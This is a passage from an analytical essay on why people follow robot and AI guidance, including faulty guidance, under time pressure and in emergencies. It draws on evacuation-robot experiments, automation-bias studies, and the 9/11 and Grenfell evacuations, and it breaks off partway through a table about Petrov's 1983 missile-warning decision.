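The researchers suggested that the robot may have become an authority figure that people were more likely to trust under time pressure. Its lettering and lights could have contributed. However, the robot in the online emergency also had emergency signs and waving arms, and it still lost about half its followers after a failure, so if authority explains why people followed the robot in the staged fire, that authority must have depended on more than appearance.

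The robot's physical presence is one possible explanation. Wagner and colleagues cite an experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues in which people threw books in the trash when a robot in the same room told them to, but not when the robot gave the instruction over video. In *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (2016), the security writer Bruce Schneier wondered whether people would trust the robot more or less than a man in a hazmat suit or an obviously panicky student. The staged fire did not include a person pointing the same way for comparison, so we cannot tell whether the volunteers were deferring to a robot or to anything that pointed confidently.

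People may also follow a poor guide because they think they have no better information. Most volunteers said afterwards that the robot seemed to know more than they did, or that nobody would program it to lead people astray. In the online emergency, 31 people used a bad robot again. Eight of them said it did better than a person alone, and six expected it to improve. Following a poor guide can make sense in an unfamiliar maze, but this explanation is weaker for a building the volunteers had just entered through a marked door, unless they assumed the robot knew where the fire was.

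Curiosity was a more common reason online, where 13 of the 31 cited it. People in real danger would presumably be less curious about a faulty robot, so even the online figure may overstate how often they would give it a second chance.

Volunteers may also have followed the robot to be polite, or because they thought they had to in order to finish the experiment. The Christian Science Monitor reports that the researchers suggested both explanations. Both are plausible because the experimenters had begun by asking people to follow the robot. But people sometimes comply with robots even when they don't know they are in an experiment. In a dormitory study that Wagner and colleagues describe, a robot waited outside a locked door and asked passersby to let it in. Groups did so about 70% of the time. Fifteen people thought the robot might be a bomb threat, and 13 of them let it in anyway. Opening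 a door is different from following directions in a fire, but the study shows people complying with a robot they had reason to distrust.

Several volunteers dismissed the risk as part of the experiment, and others saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel that the threat was immediate. However, people who found the emergency realistic also followed the robot, so disbelief cannot be the whole explanation. Wagner and colleagues also suggest that stress leads people to focus on the most obvious route and ignore the rest. The two explanations could apply to different volunteers, but it is hard to see how one person could be both unconcerned and too frightened to think.

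Finally, following the robot may have been reasonable. Like the driver near the wildfire, a volunteer could be right to follow guidance that was probably wrong if going back through the smoke might kill her and following the robot might only lead to a dead end. If the dead end was more dangerous, she should have gone back. The staged fire did not establish which danger was greater, so the robot's record alone does not show that the volunteers chose wrongly. Following its guidance to the dark room is harder to defend, because people could see that the room had no obvious exit.

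What volunteers said about trust does not establish why they followed the robot. Of those asked whether they trusted it, 81% indicated that following it meant they did. Wagner and colleagues think these people inferred their trust from what they had done. A designer who relied on their answers could mistake a failure to notice the exit sign for trust in the robot.

### What smoke machines, screens and headsets can show

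Researchers cannot put volunteers in a real fire. Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues (2022) explain in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* that a convincing fake emergency could put people at risk if they panic, while an unconvincing one produces data of uncertain value. Even when the simulation is realistic, volunteers know they are in an experiment.

In a fire staged with a smoke machine in a real hallway, people have to notice an actual sign and decide where to walk with a physical robot beside them. This makes the staged fire good evidence that a robot can draw people away from a familiar exit, but much weaker evidence of how many people would follow a faulty robot in a real fire. Physical experiments are also hard to run on a large scale. Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*,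 built their models of how people move behind a guide robot from video of just 14 people.

Real danger might narrow people's attention further and make them more likely to follow a robot, or it might make them more careful about whom they follow. In the online experiments, 85% of people chose the robot in the first round when a bonus was at stake, but only 70% did when survival was, which suggests slightly greater care. Some of those who refused said they did not want to put their lives in the hands of a machine. However, the two experiments used different-looking robots, so the stakes may not explain the whole difference.

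Virtual reality lets researchers stage events that they couldn't stage in a real hallway. In the 2022 method, participants first meet a physical robot, then put on a headset and walk through virtual buildings with controllers on their feet. The robot tells them that they may leave by any exit and has them lead the way out of one building. Later it makes two obvious navigation errors. Then either a gunman enters or thick smoke fills the building and bystanders collapse, and the robot leads participants away from clearly marked exits.

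This design addresses two of the main weaknesses of the staged fire. Participants have practiced leaving without the robot's guidance, so they should know they have a choice. Eye tracking can distinguish people who saw an exit sign and ignored it from people who never saw it. The 2022 paper describes the method and the team's predictions but reports no results. The researchers expected people to follow even an unreliable robot, and they planned to check the virtual results against physical experiments.

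A later comparison suggests that such checks need to cover more than trust scores. Dallas, Getachew and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming*, gave 28 people a security job in which patrolling robots alerted them to intruders. Half worked in real campus buildings and half in an on-screen copy of them. The groups did not differ significantly in performance, situational awareness or reported trust.

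People in the real buildings mostly stayed in the monitoring room, and some wanted to see intruders for themselves before an alert arrived. One participant called the robots "glorified security cameras." People in the virtual version patrolled more and trusted the robots because their alerts had proved accurate. A trust score would not show this difference, which matters for predicting whether people will check an instruction before acting on it.

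With 14 people in each group, the comparison could reliably detect only large differences, so it does not show that trust is the same in both settings. It also used a screen instead of a headset, and the task was not an evacuation. The results complicate the idea that a robot's physical presence makes people defer to it, since the people who shared a building with the robots were, if anything, more inclined to check. But unlike the volunteers in the smoky hallway, they had time to check and monitors to check with.

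### Believing robots outside emergencies

Two studies from 2025 found people siding with robots when nobody was in danger or under time pressure. In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) showed 176 people a video in which a home healthcare robot tells a user to take medication at 4 p.m., although the user remembers being told 5 p.m. When asked to imagine being the user, 113 chose the robot's time and 53 chose the remembered one.

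In some versions of the video, the robot explained where its information came from and showed its records. This changed what people thought had caused the conflict. Half of those who got no explanation thought the user had made a mistake, while those who got an explanation most often thought somebody else had altered the schedule. But the explanation did not significantly change their decisions. With it, 52 of 88 people accepted the time the robot gave, compared with 61 of 88 without it. Giving a reason may therefore lead people to think of possible errors without acting on their doubts.

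The preference for the robot may not show a tendency toward overtrust, though Wang and colleagues describe it that way. A written schedule is often more reliable than memory, and the person relying on memory in the video was fictional. The video did not show that the robot was wrong, or what harm would come from taking the medication an hour early.

In the other study, some of the robot's advice was definitely wrong. Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, had 80 students search an outdoor area for coded cubes with a robotic dog, which a hidden researcher controlled. The dog was either good or bad at finding useful cubes, and it either followed the students and reacted to their successes and failures or kept its distance. Each student then solved nine reasoning puzzles after seeing the dog's suggested answers, five of which were wrong.

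Students who had worked with an incompetent but attentive dog chose its wrong answers about as often as students who had worked with a competent one. Students whose dog had been both incompetent and distant chose its wrong answers less often. An attentive manner made up for poor performance even though the researchers had told everyone that the dog was still in training and might make mistakes. One student trusted the dog "because it made me feel that I could count on it."

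Some of the agreement may be coincidence, since students could have picked the same wrong answers to hard puzzles without help. Coincidence would not easily explain the difference between the groups, although the difference between the attentive and distant incompetent dogs was only borderline significant. If the effect also occurs in emergencies, people could keep trusting a guide that waits for them and responds to them, even after it has gone wrong. Neither study tested this, and the students could take their time and would not be hurt by a wrong answer.

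## How time pressure changes the use of AI advice

People in an emergency rarely have as long to think as the students with the robotic dog did. This time pressure might make them follow AI advice more often, and it might also make them follow wrong AI advice more often, which is over-following. The first effect could be good, because most of the advice from a decent system is right and following it saves time. Recent experiments give mixed evidence on both effects.

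### Counting right and wrong advice separately

In a hypothetical example, an app gives directions to 200 drivers who have plenty of time, and 160 of them get correct directions.

| | Followed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 120 | 40 |
| Wrong advice | 20 | 20 |

These drivers follow 70% of the directions, including 75% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. They can therefore tell right directions from wrong ones to some extent, and 140 of them make the correct choice.

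Now suppose that another 200 drivers are in a hurry and follow 160 directions instead of 140. They might follow 140 right directions and, as before, 20 wrong ones. Over-following has then not increased, and 160 drivers choose correctly. Or they might follow 128 right directions and 32 wrong ones, which is 80% of each. Those drivers have stopped distinguishing right directions from wrong ones, and only 136 choose correctly. An experimenter who recorded only how often drivers followed the app would see the same increase in both cases.

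A combined score can also be misleading. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment on different ways of presenting AI advice without time pressure. The fullest presentation raised the share of appropriate decisions, in which people followed right advice or overrode wrong advice, from 61.8% to 66.9%. Yet people were no better at telling right advice from wrong. They followed more of both kinds, with right advice followed in 58.0% of all trials, up from 50.8%, and wrong advice in 16.1%, up from 14.1%. The score improved because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice. If following wrong advice did more than about 3.6 times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the new presentation would have left people worse off.

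Someone who gives the same wrong answer as the machine may have reached it alone, so researchers can ask for an answer, show the advice, then ask again. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) used this kind of comparison to measure how often people who started out wrong used right advice to correct themselves, and how often people who started out right kept their answer despite wrong advice.

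When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far people move toward the advice. Someone who first estimates 20, sees an AI estimate of 40 and settles on 30 has moved halfway, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. The calculation is the same whether 40 was right or wrong, so a rise in this weight under time pressure is evidence that people rely more on the advice, but not that they have become worse at rejecting bad advice.

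### Prescribing for imaginary aliens

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked people to choose medicines for sick aliens. Each puzzle listed an alien's symptoms and rules connecting symptoms to medicines. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one that would still work 20% of the time, and a wrong one the other 20%. Some participants saw the recommendation with the puzzle, and others saw it only after giving a first answer. A third group got a random mix of both formats and puzzles without advice, and a smaller group never got advice. People under time pressure saw one clock for the whole session and another that counted down 60 seconds for each alien.

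In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the clocks. In the second, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with clocks throughout or with none. The table shows how often people gave the AI's answer when it was wrong or second-best.

| When people saw the advice | First experiment, no clocks | First experiment, clocks | Second experiment, no clocks | Second experiment, clocks |
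|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the puzzle | 51% | 56% | 41% | 59% |
| After a first answer | 37% | 42% | 36% | 44% |
| Random mix | 59% | 65% | 50% | 44% |

The increase from 41% to 59% is the best evidence that hurried people rely too much on advice they see first. The corresponding increase in the first experiment was small enough to be due to chance. People who had worked under a time limit may have kept working quickly after it was removed, which would have reduced the difference between the conditions. Even so, only one of the two experiments clearly supports the finding.

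The percentages overstate over-following as the term is usually understood, because they include people who accepted a second-best medicine that would still have treated the alien. Swaroop and colleagues also measured accuracy and speed, but not how often people followed the best advice. Without that figure, it is unclear whether time pressure made people worse at spotting bad recommendations or just more willing to accept any recommendation.

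The extra over-following did little damage. On a scale where the best medicine scored 1 and the second-best 0.5, hurried people who saw the advice first averaged 0.74, against 0.51 for hurried people with no AI. Those who had to answer before seeing it averaged 0.76 but took 55 seconds per alien instead of 41. When other patients are waiting, there is a good case for showing the advice first.

Some people over-followed the AI's advice more than others, and those who did so most in the first ten minutes of the second experiment tended to do so in the last ten. Personality questionnaires barely predicted who these people would be. In the first experiment, people's behavior in an opening block predicted their later behavior if the block had clocks but not if it didn't, although only 41 people were in that comparison. If this result holds up, designers can't learn how someone will use a system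 under time pressure by watching them use it without any.

### When hurry reduces the use of good advice

In experiments from 2026, Shaw and Nave measured separately how often people followed right and wrong advice, with and without a time limit. They gave 485 people seven short reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, and a chatbot secretly set to give either the right answer or the tempting one. About half the participants had 30 seconds per puzzle. Among those who consulted the chatbot, people with the time limit followed right advice less often (67.4%, compared with 80.3% without the limit) but followed wrong advice almost as often (72.3%, compared with 74.6%).

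Some people may have run out of time before they could enter the chatbot's answer, and the gap between the two changes was not statistically significant. Still, there is no sign that hurried people followed the chatbot more. Even people with unlimited time were only about six percentage points more likely to follow it when it was right.

Haduong and Smith asked 302 participants to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task on which people do little better than chance. In some rounds, participants had to answer within 30 seconds to earn a bonus. When AI advice came with a chatbot's written explanation, this deadline made them less likely to correct a wrong first answer and less likely to keep a right one. They rushed more than they needed to, taking 20 seconds on average. Overall, though, participants judged the reviews more accurately with these explanations than without them,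 even though the chatbot could write one for either verdict.

The idea that hurried people stay closer to whichever answer came first, the AI's or their own, accounts for some of this disagreement. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares two earlier experiments. In the one by Rastogi and colleagues, people saw an AI prediction at the start, and those with more time moved further away from it when it was wrong. In the one by Cao and colleagues, people made up their own minds first, and those with more time were more willing to switch to the AI's answer.

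This fits the rise in over-following among people who saw the aliens' prescriptions at once, and the failure of hurried participants to correct their own wrong verdicts on hotel reviews. It does not explain why the hurried participants also gave up more of their right verdicts, so rushing must do some harm besides fixing people on a starting point. Perhaps they had fewer reasons in mind to defend their first answers.

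### Faces and tumor cells

In two studies where people judged images, they used AI advice more under time pressure but did not clearly accept its errors more often. In the first, Hua, Hancock and Carragher's *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025), 129 people saw pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. They decided whether both photos showed the same person, saw a simulated recognition system's verdict, and decided again. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

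Participants changed their verdict on 17.7% of the pairs they had seen for two seconds and 14.8% of those they had seen for ten. A designer would want part of this extra reliance on the system. The shorter look made first answers worse, so people disagreed more often with a system that was usually right and had more chances to change their answers.

The researchers expected hurried people to accept more of the system's errors. They did not detect this effect, but the system made only two errors at each viewing time. On the pairs the system got wrong, people's accuracy fell by 44% after they saw the advice if they had viewed the pair for two seconds, and by 31% if they had viewed it for ten. The difference was in the expected direction, and a larger set of errors might have confirmed it.

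Participants were most likely to switch to the system's verdict when they had been guessing, whether that verdict was right or wrong. They also rejected enough correct verdicts that their final accuracy was about 79%, well below what the system achieved alone.

In the second study, *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. For half the images, they had a ten-second countdown. The average weight they gave the AI rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a modest but statistically significant increase.

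Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as an outright error if it fell on the wrong side of 25% tumor cells, the minimum for a common DNA test. With the countdown, experts whose unaided estimates were on the correct side followed the AI to the wrong side in 19 of 280 assessments, the same number as without it. These errors were larger under time pressure, averaging 28 percentage points from the true value compared with 19 without the countdown. The difference in size is based on 19 cases in each condition, and some experts might have changed their estimates over two weeks even without AI.

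Even so, the AI's estimates made the experts more accurate overall, reducing their average error under the countdown from 15.3 percentage points to 12.2.

### How much experience protects

The more experienced pathologists gave the AI's advice less weight. This helps them when the advice is wrong but hurts them when it is right, so it does not necessarily mean they are better at judging the advice.

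In a 2023 experiment, experience only partly protected radiologists from wrong advice. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were correct, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When the suggestions were wrong, inexperienced radiologists graded 19.8% correctly, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%.

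It is unclear how much of the drop the suggestions caused. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, notes that the researchers did not test the radiologists without AI, so some of those mammograms may have been hard to read anyway. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) adds that the system made far more errors than those in clinical use and that no patient's care depended on the answers.

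Sánchez also describes a small eye-tracking study that did include unaided reading. Ten readers from Britain's breast-screening program were tested on a set of cancers that the AI had missed. Their median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with the AI's prompts on screen. These are errors of omission, because the readers missed cancers without having been given a wrong instruction.

Training does not reliably prevent this either. In another trial in the same review, all 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI, but those who received suggestions with planted errors still reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

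### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Most of these experiments force people to choose an answer. In an emergency, people can also admit that they don't know and look for more information, as they do when they mill. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether offering people AI advice makes them less willing to admit that they don't know. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and always let them decline to answer. They picked questions that their AI model almost always got wrong.

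In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%. In an experiment that measured confidence, people with access to the AI averaged 76 out of 100 and those without it averaged 30, although those with AI gave about a third as many correct answers.

Paying people ten cents for a correct answer and charging them ten cents for a wrong one helped a little. With a reminder of the stakes before every question, people declined to answer 41% of the questions when they had no AI and 8% when they had it. They did no better when the advice appeared automatically, as evacuation alerts and rerouting messages usually do, than when they had to request it.

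Marcoccia and colleagues did not vary time pressure, and declining to answer a film question has no consequences, while standing still near a fire may be very dangerous. Ending people's hesitation is useful when the advice is right, but in an emergency, wrong advice may end it just as effectively. For example, a driver who would have pulled over to look at the smoke may instead make a turn because the app suggested it.

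### Deciding before seeing the advice

If hurried people stay close to the first answer they consider, an obvious remedy is to have them assess the situation and settle on their own answer before they see the advice. If the two then disagree, they know at least one answer is wrong and have a reason to look again. People who see the advice first may never form a conflicting view.

Under time pressure in the second alien experiment, people who answered before seeing the AI's advice over-followed it 44% of the time, compared with 59% for people who saw it at once. Among people who got a random mix of the two formats, those most prone to over-following got 70% of hard puzzles right when they had to answer first and 55% when they saw the advice at once. The others were about as accurate either way, but answering first took them longer.

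Deciding first has limits even when there is time for it. The people matching faces all decided first, and many still gave up correct answers when the system was wrong. Mastrianni and colleagues point to earlier studies in which deciding first made people less likely to accept AI recommendations, whether right or wrong. Users also found systems that made them decide first less useful. In the two-by-two table, deciding first can move people from "followed" to "rejected" in both rows.

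People often assume at first that an alarm is nothing serious. If an alert asked them to decide for themselves whether to leave before telling them to go, many would decide to stay, and time pressure would make them less likely to change their minds. Deciding before seeing the advice works better for choosing a route. By then the person is already leaving, and a family that has picked out two roads in advance can compare them with the app's directions.

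In some emergencies, people cannot form their own answer before seeing the AI's. A pilot with seconds to avoid another aircraft has no time to work out a maneuver and then compare it with the one the cockpit system recommends. Answering first added 14 seconds to each alien puzzle, and in that time a car at 50 kilometers an hour travels almost 200 meters. A stranger in a smoky building may have time, but she can base a first answer only on the way she came in.

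In slower emergencies, a system may be able to use time that people already spend waiting. Mastrianni and colleagues tested this with 35 medical providers, who had limited time to decide whether simulated injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Details of each case arrived gradually, and the AI's recommendation came at the end. Many providers had formed a view by then and used the recommendation to check it. With the AI's information and recommendations, providers made more correct decisions than with no AI and took no longer, even though some recommendations were wrong. A summary of the patient's information without a recommendation did not significantly improve their decisions. Some providers worried that recommendations would bias them, and in a real trauma room it is harder to know when the last detail has arrived.

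### How far puzzles and images stand in for danger

None of these experiments put anyone in danger, and "time pressure" meant something different in each. Participants matching faces saw them only briefly but had no time limit for answering. Those prescribing medicine to aliens could continue after their countdown ended. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists normally feel rushed because of the number of cases waiting, not because of a ten-second timer. Someone in a burning building may not know whether she has two minutes or twenty to get out.

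The advice was also unusually bad. It was wrong or second-best in 40% of the alien puzzles and wrong about half the time in Shaw and Nave's study. Researchers need errors to study, but people who see errors that often have more reason to be on guard than a driver whose app has worked for years. The face-matching study had a more realistic error rate, which left too few errors to settle its main question.

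Evidence is mixed on whether higher stakes make people more careful with AI advice. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) reports that people took longer over their decisions when more was at stake but, if anything, deferred more to wrong AI advice, though this difference was not statistically significant. Shaw and Nave combined small payments for correct answers with immediate feedback on each answer. People then rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers instead of 20%, and followed slightly more of its right ones. This is the clearest case in this research of people getting better at telling good advice from bad, but it depended at least partly on feedback that a driver near a wildfire would get only after making the turn.

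Puzzles also leave out much of what people would use to judge the advice. Participants who prescribed medicine for aliens had everything they needed on the screen, and they had to work through the rules again to check a recommendation. In a fire, people may be able to check an instruction just by looking down a corridor, although the staged evacuations showed that they may not look. The percentages in these studies are therefore a poor guide to how many people would follow a wrong instruction in a real emergency. The tendency to stay with whatever came first is more likely to carry over, because it has appeared in several different tasks and requires only a shortage of time.

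## Which cues lead people to judge for themselves

People following bad guidance often get signs that it is wrong. They may see smoke ahead, notice a crowd running the other way, or take a call from someone watching the building on television. Such a cue is useful only if it turns up more often when the guidance is wrong than when it is right. In real evacuations, people have escaped by acting on these cues against official advice, but the same kinds of cues have also turned people away from the only way out.

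### Danger that people can see or smell

On September 11, 2001, a plane hit the North Tower of the World Trade Center at 8:46 a.m. About 8,500 people were in the South Tower, which a second plane hit 16 minutes later. NIST, the federal standards institute, used survivors' recollections to reconstruct an announcement that staff made over the South Tower's loudspeakers at about 9:00. Staff said that there was a fire in the other tower, that the South Tower was secure, and that people should return to their offices. About a minute before the second plane hit, they announced that people could begin an orderly evacuation if conditions on their floor warranted it. The 9/11 Commission, the national inquiry into the attacks, puts the first advice to stay or return to offices at about 8:49.

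Between 86% and 91% of the South Tower survivors in NIST's telephone survey had started to leave before the second plane hit, and 41% were already outside. NIST asked 363 survivors for their main reason for leaving.

| Main reason for leaving the South Tower | Share of survivors |
|---|---|
| What they had observed of the North Tower | 26% |
| Someone told them to leave | 21% |
| They were afraid or felt in danger | 17% |
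| Friends or coworkers were leaving | 11% |
| Their experience of the 1993 bombing | 6% |
| The second plane hit their building | 6% |
| Something else | 7% |

One person between the 90th and 99th floors saw a huge fireball, smelled fuel, phoned home and left. A survivor from between the 50th and 59th floors saw similar signs, burning paper and a hole in the other tower, but stood with coworkers "kind of paralyzed" while they looked for guidance.

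It is harder to establish how many people followed the announcement. In a companion study for NIST, Fahy and Proulx analyzed accounts that 184 South Tower survivors had given, mostly to the media. Of the 96 people who mentioned the announcement, 69 ignored it and kept going down, while 16 stayed in their offices or turned back. But journalists tend to seek dramatic stories, and many people who obeyed on the upper floors did not live to give an account. NIST estimated that about 630 people in the tower died. Only 11 of them had started the morning below the 78th floor, the lowest floor the plane hit.

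The people who left had not worked out that the announcement was wrong. Nobody in either tower seems to have expected a second plane, and a fire next door was no evidence that one was coming. The 9/11 Commission thought it understandable that people were told to stay, because moving thousands of people looked dangerous in itself and conditions outside were hazardous. One person who walked out at 9:03 was hit by a falling piece of metal and lost so much blood that they went into shock. The Commission found it harder to understand why staff sent some people who had reached the lobby back to their offices.

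Visible danger also turned people away from a usable route. After the impact, Stairwell A was the only way down for people above the 78th floor. A survivor from a floor in the 70s said a coworker opened the door to that stairwell and found it pitch black and full of smoke. The group turned away, found that debris had cut off the other two stairwells, and went back. At least 18 people on or above the impact floors escaped down Stairwell A. The smoke was good evidence that the stairwell was dangerous, but people could not judge from it whether the others were worse.

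### Where everyone else is going

A crowd's movements can be informative because people in front may have seen something those behind have not. In the South Tower, a fifth of survivors said they chose a stairwell by following others. One person on a floor between 90 and 99 saw coworkers grab their bags and felt no need to investigate.

Nayyar and Wagner, in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2019), tested what happens when a crowd and a robot disagree. They recruited 480 people online to walk through a simulated office. A robot guided each person to a meeting room, either directly or after an obvious figure-eight detour around some offices. In a pilot test, only 64% of people rated the robot that took the detour as a bad guide.

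An emergency then began, and participants had 40 seconds to find an exit. One robot led some participants all the way to an exit on the right, while others saw robots standing at junctions and pointing from one to the next. Half the participants also saw a crowd of animated people running to the left. The two exits were equally far away, and neither was visible from the meeting room. The table shows how many people followed the robots.

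| What participants had seen | One robot led the whole way | Robots only pointed |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, crowd going the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake, crowd going the other way | 12% | 3% |

Without a crowd, the robot's earlier mistake reduced the share of people who followed it by 15 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The crowd alone reduced it by 30 points. Together, they had a larger effect than the separate results would suggest. If each had reduced following by the same proportion as it did alone, about 36% of people would still have followed the robot, but only 12% did. One plausible reason is that people who doubted the robot needed somewhere else to go, and the crowd showed them a second exit.

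Robots that only pointed had almost no influence once a crowd appeared. One or two people out of 60 followed them, and close to 90% followed the crowd.

The experiment measured which cue was more persuasive, not whether people judged well. Nobody gained by leaving the robot, since the other exit was no closer, and the animated crowd had no knowledge of the emergency. A real crowd may not know much either, because fifty people could be following the first three, who were guessing.

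The online participants were sitting at computers, in no danger. People in real buildings have followed robots far more readily. All 26 participants in the main test of Georgia Tech's staged fire did so. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off an unexpected smoke alarm during an in-person experiment with 112 people, and about 95% followed a robot to a distant, less familiar exit. The online percentages are therefore a poor guide to what people would do in a real building. The finding that a crowd and an earlier mistake reinforce each other is more interesting, but only repeating the experiment in a building would show whether it holds there.

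### Giving people a reason to leave the crowd

If the crowd is heading for a jammed exit, designers will want people to follow the robot instead. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) used the same simulation to test whether a short message would persuade them. All 238 people in the analysis had seen the robot make a mistake and then saw the crowd run the other way. The robot showed each of them one of four messages, and the researchers compared the results with those of the 2019 group, which had seen no message.

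| Message asking people to follow the robot | Share who followed |
|---|---|
| No message (2019 group) | 12% |
| A request with no reason | 22% |
| "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

The message about the closest exit worked best, and almost as many people followed that robot as followed the crowd. Another message offered only the fact that the robot was a robot, which is no reason to follow it, and did not work significantly better than no message. The reminder that the robot was an emergency robot did work significantly better than no message, although it gave no information about the route.

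In another experiment with 116 people, a long message described how the robot knew about the building's exits and the location of the emergency. It persuaded no more people than a short one and added about seven seconds to the evacuation. This supports Wagner's advice to keep explanations brief but not leave them out.

The most persuasive reason, that the robot's exit was closer than the crowd's, was untrue, and people could not check it because both exits were out of sight. The researchers also did not test a robot whose directions were wrong. The results therefore show that a reason can persuade people to follow a robot again after it makes a mistake, but not that it helps them tell a good route from a bad one.

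### When the advice fails in front of people

A mistake in the guidance during the emergency is a more relevant warning than an earlier mistake, because it involves the task people now need the guidance for. Some official advice also depends on an assumption, and people can see when that assumption no longer holds.

The "stay put" advice at Grenfell Tower, a 25-story apartment block in London, assumed that walls and floors would contain a fire in one apartment, so everyone else would be safer at home than on the stairs. On June 14, 2017, fire spread up the outside of the tower through combustible cladding. Most residents of the apartments directly above the one where it began left within minutes. Inside Housing's *Rapid spread of smoke to lobbies a key event in Grenfell deaths* cites expert evidence that some ran out half dressed with a phone, a passport and the children. Most got out without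 difficulty, but some saw that the advice had failed without knowing which way to go, and went up to the top floor, where they later died.

A timeline in the Jersey Evening Post shows that 168 of 297 occupants had left the building by 1:50 a.m. Lawless, reporting for the Associated Press, writes that 187 people were out and 107 were still inside at 2:47, when the fire brigade's commander finally told everyone to leave. Of those 107, 36 escaped and 71 died. The two sources use slightly different totals, but together they suggest that only about 20 people got out in the hour before the advice changed.

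The official inquiry found that the fire brigade should have withdrawn the stay-put advice between 1:30 and 1:50, according to Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 54*. The stairs were still passable when the brigade could have done so, and the BBC's *Grenfell* quotes the inquiry's conclusion that "more lives could have been saved." By 2:47, smoke had filled the staircase and landings.

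These counts do not show how many people stayed because of the advice. Smoke or disability may have kept some of the 107 inside, and some of those who left early may never have heard any advice. But residents could not rely on seeing the danger for themselves, because flames did not begin to spread to the south side of the tower until about 2:20. Somebody in a south-facing apartment who waited to see fire at the window would have stayed at least half an hour past the latest time the advice should have ended.

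People can also mistake a correction for an error. Wagner points out that evacuees may become confused if robots redirect them because the emergency has changed, especially if they have to go back the way they came. For example, if a guide changes its directions because a staircase has filled with smoke, evacuees may think it is lost.

### A second source that disagrees

Some people in the South Tower had advice to leave before they heard the announcement to return. At 8:49 a.m., someone from Morgan Stanley phoned the police of the Port Authority, which owned the complex, and an officer said everybody should get out. Four minutes later, another officer gave the same advice to a caller on the 95th floor. Some managers told their staff to leave without waiting for the building's management. The conflict between this advice and the announcement gave people a reason to reconsider, though it did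 not show them which source was right.

Looking for a second opinion took time, and 39% of the South Tower survivors who looked for information before leaving could not find what they wanted.

Agreement between sources can also be misleading. NIST found that 911 operators and fire department dispatchers generally advised callers in the towers to stay where they were and wait for rescue, as their protocols required. Someone who doubted the loudspeaker announcement and called 911 could therefore have heard similar advice and taken it as independent confirmation, even though the operator was applying a general rule and could not see the building.

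At Grenfell, the control room decided at 2:35 to tell callers to leave, 12 minutes before the commander at the tower changed the advice. People who had called earlier had no reason to know that the advice had changed. Galea (2019), in *Interim Phase 1 Recommendations for the Grenfell Inquiry*, proposed that call handlers phone earlier callers back as a priority whenever the advice changes. He also wanted handlers to correct the common false hope of rescue by helicopter, because people who see or hear one may head for the roof or stop trying to get out. A police helicopter had been at Grenfell since 1:45.

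### What experience and training add

Local knowledge can help people notice that something is unusual and take another route without searching for one. Of the 435 people whose accounts Fahy and Proulx analyzed from both towers, 41 had been at the World Trade Center during the 1993 bombing. They described themselves as better prepared, and three said the experience had made them start leaving immediately. Five had emergency kits with items such as flashlights and masks.

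Training can also keep people from getting out. A volunteer fire warden from a floor in the 50s of the South Tower started down the stairs, remembered the role, and took an elevator back up to look for anyone left behind. The warden was still there when the plane hit, even though an office in another city had told the warden to get out. Another survivor took Stairwell B because drills had always taught people on that floor to use it. That worked before the impact, but afterwards the same habit would have led people on the upper floors to a staircase that had been destroyed.

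People who give advice also act out of habit. The Grenfell inquiry described staying put as "an article of faith" within the fire brigade. Legal Action Group's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry phase 1 report published* quotes the inquiry's conclusion that the "best part of an hour was lost" before the commander changed the advice, although the spread of the fire should have shown that the building had failed to contain it.

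### Petrov and the missile warning

The best-known case of a person overruling an automated warning occurred on September 26, 1983. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at an early-warning center when a satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had apparently detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds. In interviews years later, Petrov said he had drawn on his training, his technical knowledge and a second source.

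| What Petrov noticed | Why it suggested a false alarm | How it could have misled him |
|---|---|---|
| The system reported only five missiles | His training had taught him to expect an all-out attack | A real attack could have started small, or the satellites could have missed other launches |
| The system was new, and he did not fully trust it | New systems often have undiscovered faults | It would have been just as new during a real attack |
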